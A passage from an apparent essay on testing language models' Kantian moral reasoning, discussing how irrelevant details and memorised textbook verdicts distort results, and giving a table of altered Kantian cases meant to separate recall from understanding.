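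Irrelevant details can also affect the answer. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which found that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. For a Kantian test, this is another form of the John Doe problem, because a detail that shouldn't matter changes the verdict.

Textbook cases add a further difficulty because language models learn from text that includes many discussions of Kant's false promise. A model can therefore give the correct verdict, and even the correct argument, by repeating what it has read. Chiu and colleagues plan to keep half of their 1,000 dilemmas private so that future models can't learn the answers. Most of the dilemmas also come from daily life, AI safety and professional ethics, so a model is unlikely to have read a Kantian verdict on them. It could still score points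 with stock phrases about not using people merely as means.

Changing a fact in a familiar case is a better way to detect recall. The table below gives three examples, with the answers that follow from Korsgaard's practical reading:

| Changed case | Answer a model might recall | Answer the test gives |
|---|---|---|
| A false promise to repay, where lenders hold the borrower's property as security and lend without believing anyone | Wrong, because nobody would believe promises | No contradiction, because the plan still works when everyone does it |
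| A prank that works only if the victim believes a false statement | Permissible, because jokes are | Wrong, because nobody would believe the statement if everyone made it |
| A lie to a murderer who has announced what he wants | Permissible, because Korsgaard defends lying to the murderer | Wrong, because he would not believe the answer if everyone in that position lied |

The false promise with security is an especially useful case because it involves no contradiction on the practical reading, but a Kantian might still condemn it under the Formula of Humanity. A model that has learned the theory should be able to generate both the practical reading's result and the caveat that this result doesn't settle whether the promise is permissible.

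The person who writes a theorem prover's assumptions can remember Kant's verdicts, even though the prover itself does not store them. Altered versions of Kant's cases are therefore a good test for provers as well as language models, provided that someone other than the writer of the background facts chooses the cases after those facts are written.
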